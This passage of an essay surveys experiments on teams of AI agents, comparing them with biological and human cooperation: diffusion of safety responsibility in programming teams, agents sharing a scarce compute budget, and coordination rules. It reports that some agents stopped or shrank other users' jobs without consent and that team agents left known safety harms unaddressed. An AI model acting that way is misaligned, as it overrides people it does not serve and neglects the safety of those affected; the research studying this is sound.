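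To check this explanation, the researchers accounted for whether any agent in a run had tested the program, discovered harm and attempted a fix, as judged by another Claude model from the agents' transcripts. Across the models, this reduced a single agent's lead over a team from about 24 points to about 4. The association may not be causal, because an agent that was more careful about safety in the first place might have done all three things and also written a safer program.

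Changing the team's organization is a more direct test. Adding a group chat helped some models, but neither that nor having agents review one another's work helped reliably. The best arrangement made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's code, and had the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. This brought teams back to about the level of a single agent. The written requirements seem to have worked by making agents more cautious, because they did not make agents more likely to test the program.

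On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was only 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the others. Diffusion of responsibility also explained the gap less clearly on this task. So more capable models do not consistently make teams safer or less safe, and the same explanation may not apply to every task.

The sepsis results still fit the comparison with an office better than the one with a body. The agents' weights and goals stayed the same, but a different division of responsibility changed what they did. The results are better evidence that roles matter than that incentives do, since no agent gained anything by leaving a problem to someone else. The programmers in this experiment seem to have treated the problem as outside their job, unlike the villager who saves herself some trouble by not confronting a shirker.

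### Copies with different users

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent a different person to serve. They tested five models in 77 scenarios, and in each scenario they compared a team of these agents to a single agent, the coordinator, that served everyone.

In one set of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers each asked an agent to complete a list of jobs overnight. The agents shared a computing budget too small for all of them. In one case the jobs needed 288 million tokens (the units of text a model produces) and the budget allowed 100 million. The score was the value of the jobs completed, as a share of the best possible result:

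| Model | Coordinator | Team that could exchange messages | Team that could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Some agents harmed one another's users even though they were copies of the same model. Agents using OpenAI's GPT models or the Chinese model Qwen stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so about once in every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so the group could gain while the person whose job was stopped lost out. West and colleagues' conditions rule out this kind of conflict in an organism.

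Larger teams did worse, as we would expect from the work on human reciprocity. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 per cent in teams of 4 to 10 per cent in teams of 16, and for one of the GPT models it fell from 82 to 25 per cent. But this doesn't look like free-riding, because an agent that does nothing presumably leaves its own user's jobs undone as well.

Adding a leader that directed the others and had no jobs of its own raised teams' scores at every size. When the researchers also told the leader to rank jobs by their value, teams of 4 and 8 did better than the coordinator, but teams of 16 still did not.

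Having a leader did not always help much. In another set of scenarios, agents made a joint food order or travel booking, and one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent received it in time to take it into account in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran the episodes in which Opus 5 teams had failed. With no other change, the teams honoured the request in 45.5 per cent of the reruns. Allowing only a leader to place the order raised this to just 47.4 per cent, while a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages raised it to 73.1 per cent.

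Instructions alone made the biggest difference in a simulated clinic, where agents tried to fit urgent patients into a full calendar by moving routine appointments. Opus 5 teams succeeded with 70.5 per cent of patients, against 84.3 per cent for the coordinator. After the researchers told the agents to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call, the teams' success rate rose to 95.3 per cent.

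Different problems needed different rules in these cases, much as Alpine villages and medieval traders needed different institutions. But the comparison with the coordinator has no human equivalent. One person doesn't have enough time and attention to do the work of sixteen people, but one AI agent may be able to do it. If a single agent can do everyone's work, a developer can replace the team with that agent, and the team's members don't need to merge.

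### When being identical gets in the way

Even agents with the same goal sometimes need to do different things. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* describes groups of nine agents that had eight jobs to complete. Each agent could send a request to A, send one to B, or wait. To finish all eight, a group had to send at least six requests to A and at least two to B.

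*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) compares groups in which all nine agents saw the same arbitrary number with groups in which each agent saw a different one. For one model, 160 of 216 requests went to A when the numbers were the same, and 158 when they were different. But with different numbers, the choices within each group were more mixed, and nine of the 24 groups completed every job.

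The cells of an embryo have a similar problem, since they carry the same genes but must become skin, nerve and muscle. They become different by responding to signals that vary across the body. An operator can similarly differentiate AI agents by giving them different roles, or apparently even different numbers. So identical agents may have less reason to compete than people do, but they also lack the variety that lets people take up different jobs without being assigned to them.

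### Reputation among copies

None of these experiments was designed to test reputation or punishment, which explanations of human cooperation rely on heavily. Paliskara and colleagues mention two projects that come closer. GovSim tests whether agents can share a resource without exhausting it, and CoopEval tests mechanisms that might sustain cooperation when agents have conflicting interests. Both score agents by their payoffs in a game, so good results would not show that agents serve real users well.

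Nowak's condition for indirect reciprocity depends on how often partners know one another's records, which suggests where reputation might work among AI agents. An agent that starts every task under a new name has no record for partners to check. If it keeps its name from one task to the next, and future partners can look up what it did, the condition could easily hold. Even then, its record would influence its behaviour only if it had been trained or instructed to care about future dealings, or if people stopped using agents with bad records.

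Copies of one model also share a reputation in a way that people rarely do. If one copy cheats a customer, the customer has good reason to distrust every other copy, since they would probably act alike in the same situation. The developer could lose business everywhere because of what one copy did, so it would have a strong incentive to prevent cheating. This would give the copies something like a shared fate through the developer's interest in keeping its customers, without any group of agents having to reproduce.

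### A test with selection in it

Researchers could test the idea of a transition more directly by adding the selection that these experiments leave out. They could train agents only as members of teams, score only the whole team's work, and copy only the most successful teams, much as Rainey's experiment did with bacterial communities. After many rounds, they could move agents into other teams or have them work alone, which is the test Wilmsen and Kost propose for living things. If the agents had become parts of a larger unit, both they and the teams they left should do much worse than before. If the agents worked just as well after a new manager explained their roles, the team would be better described as an organization.
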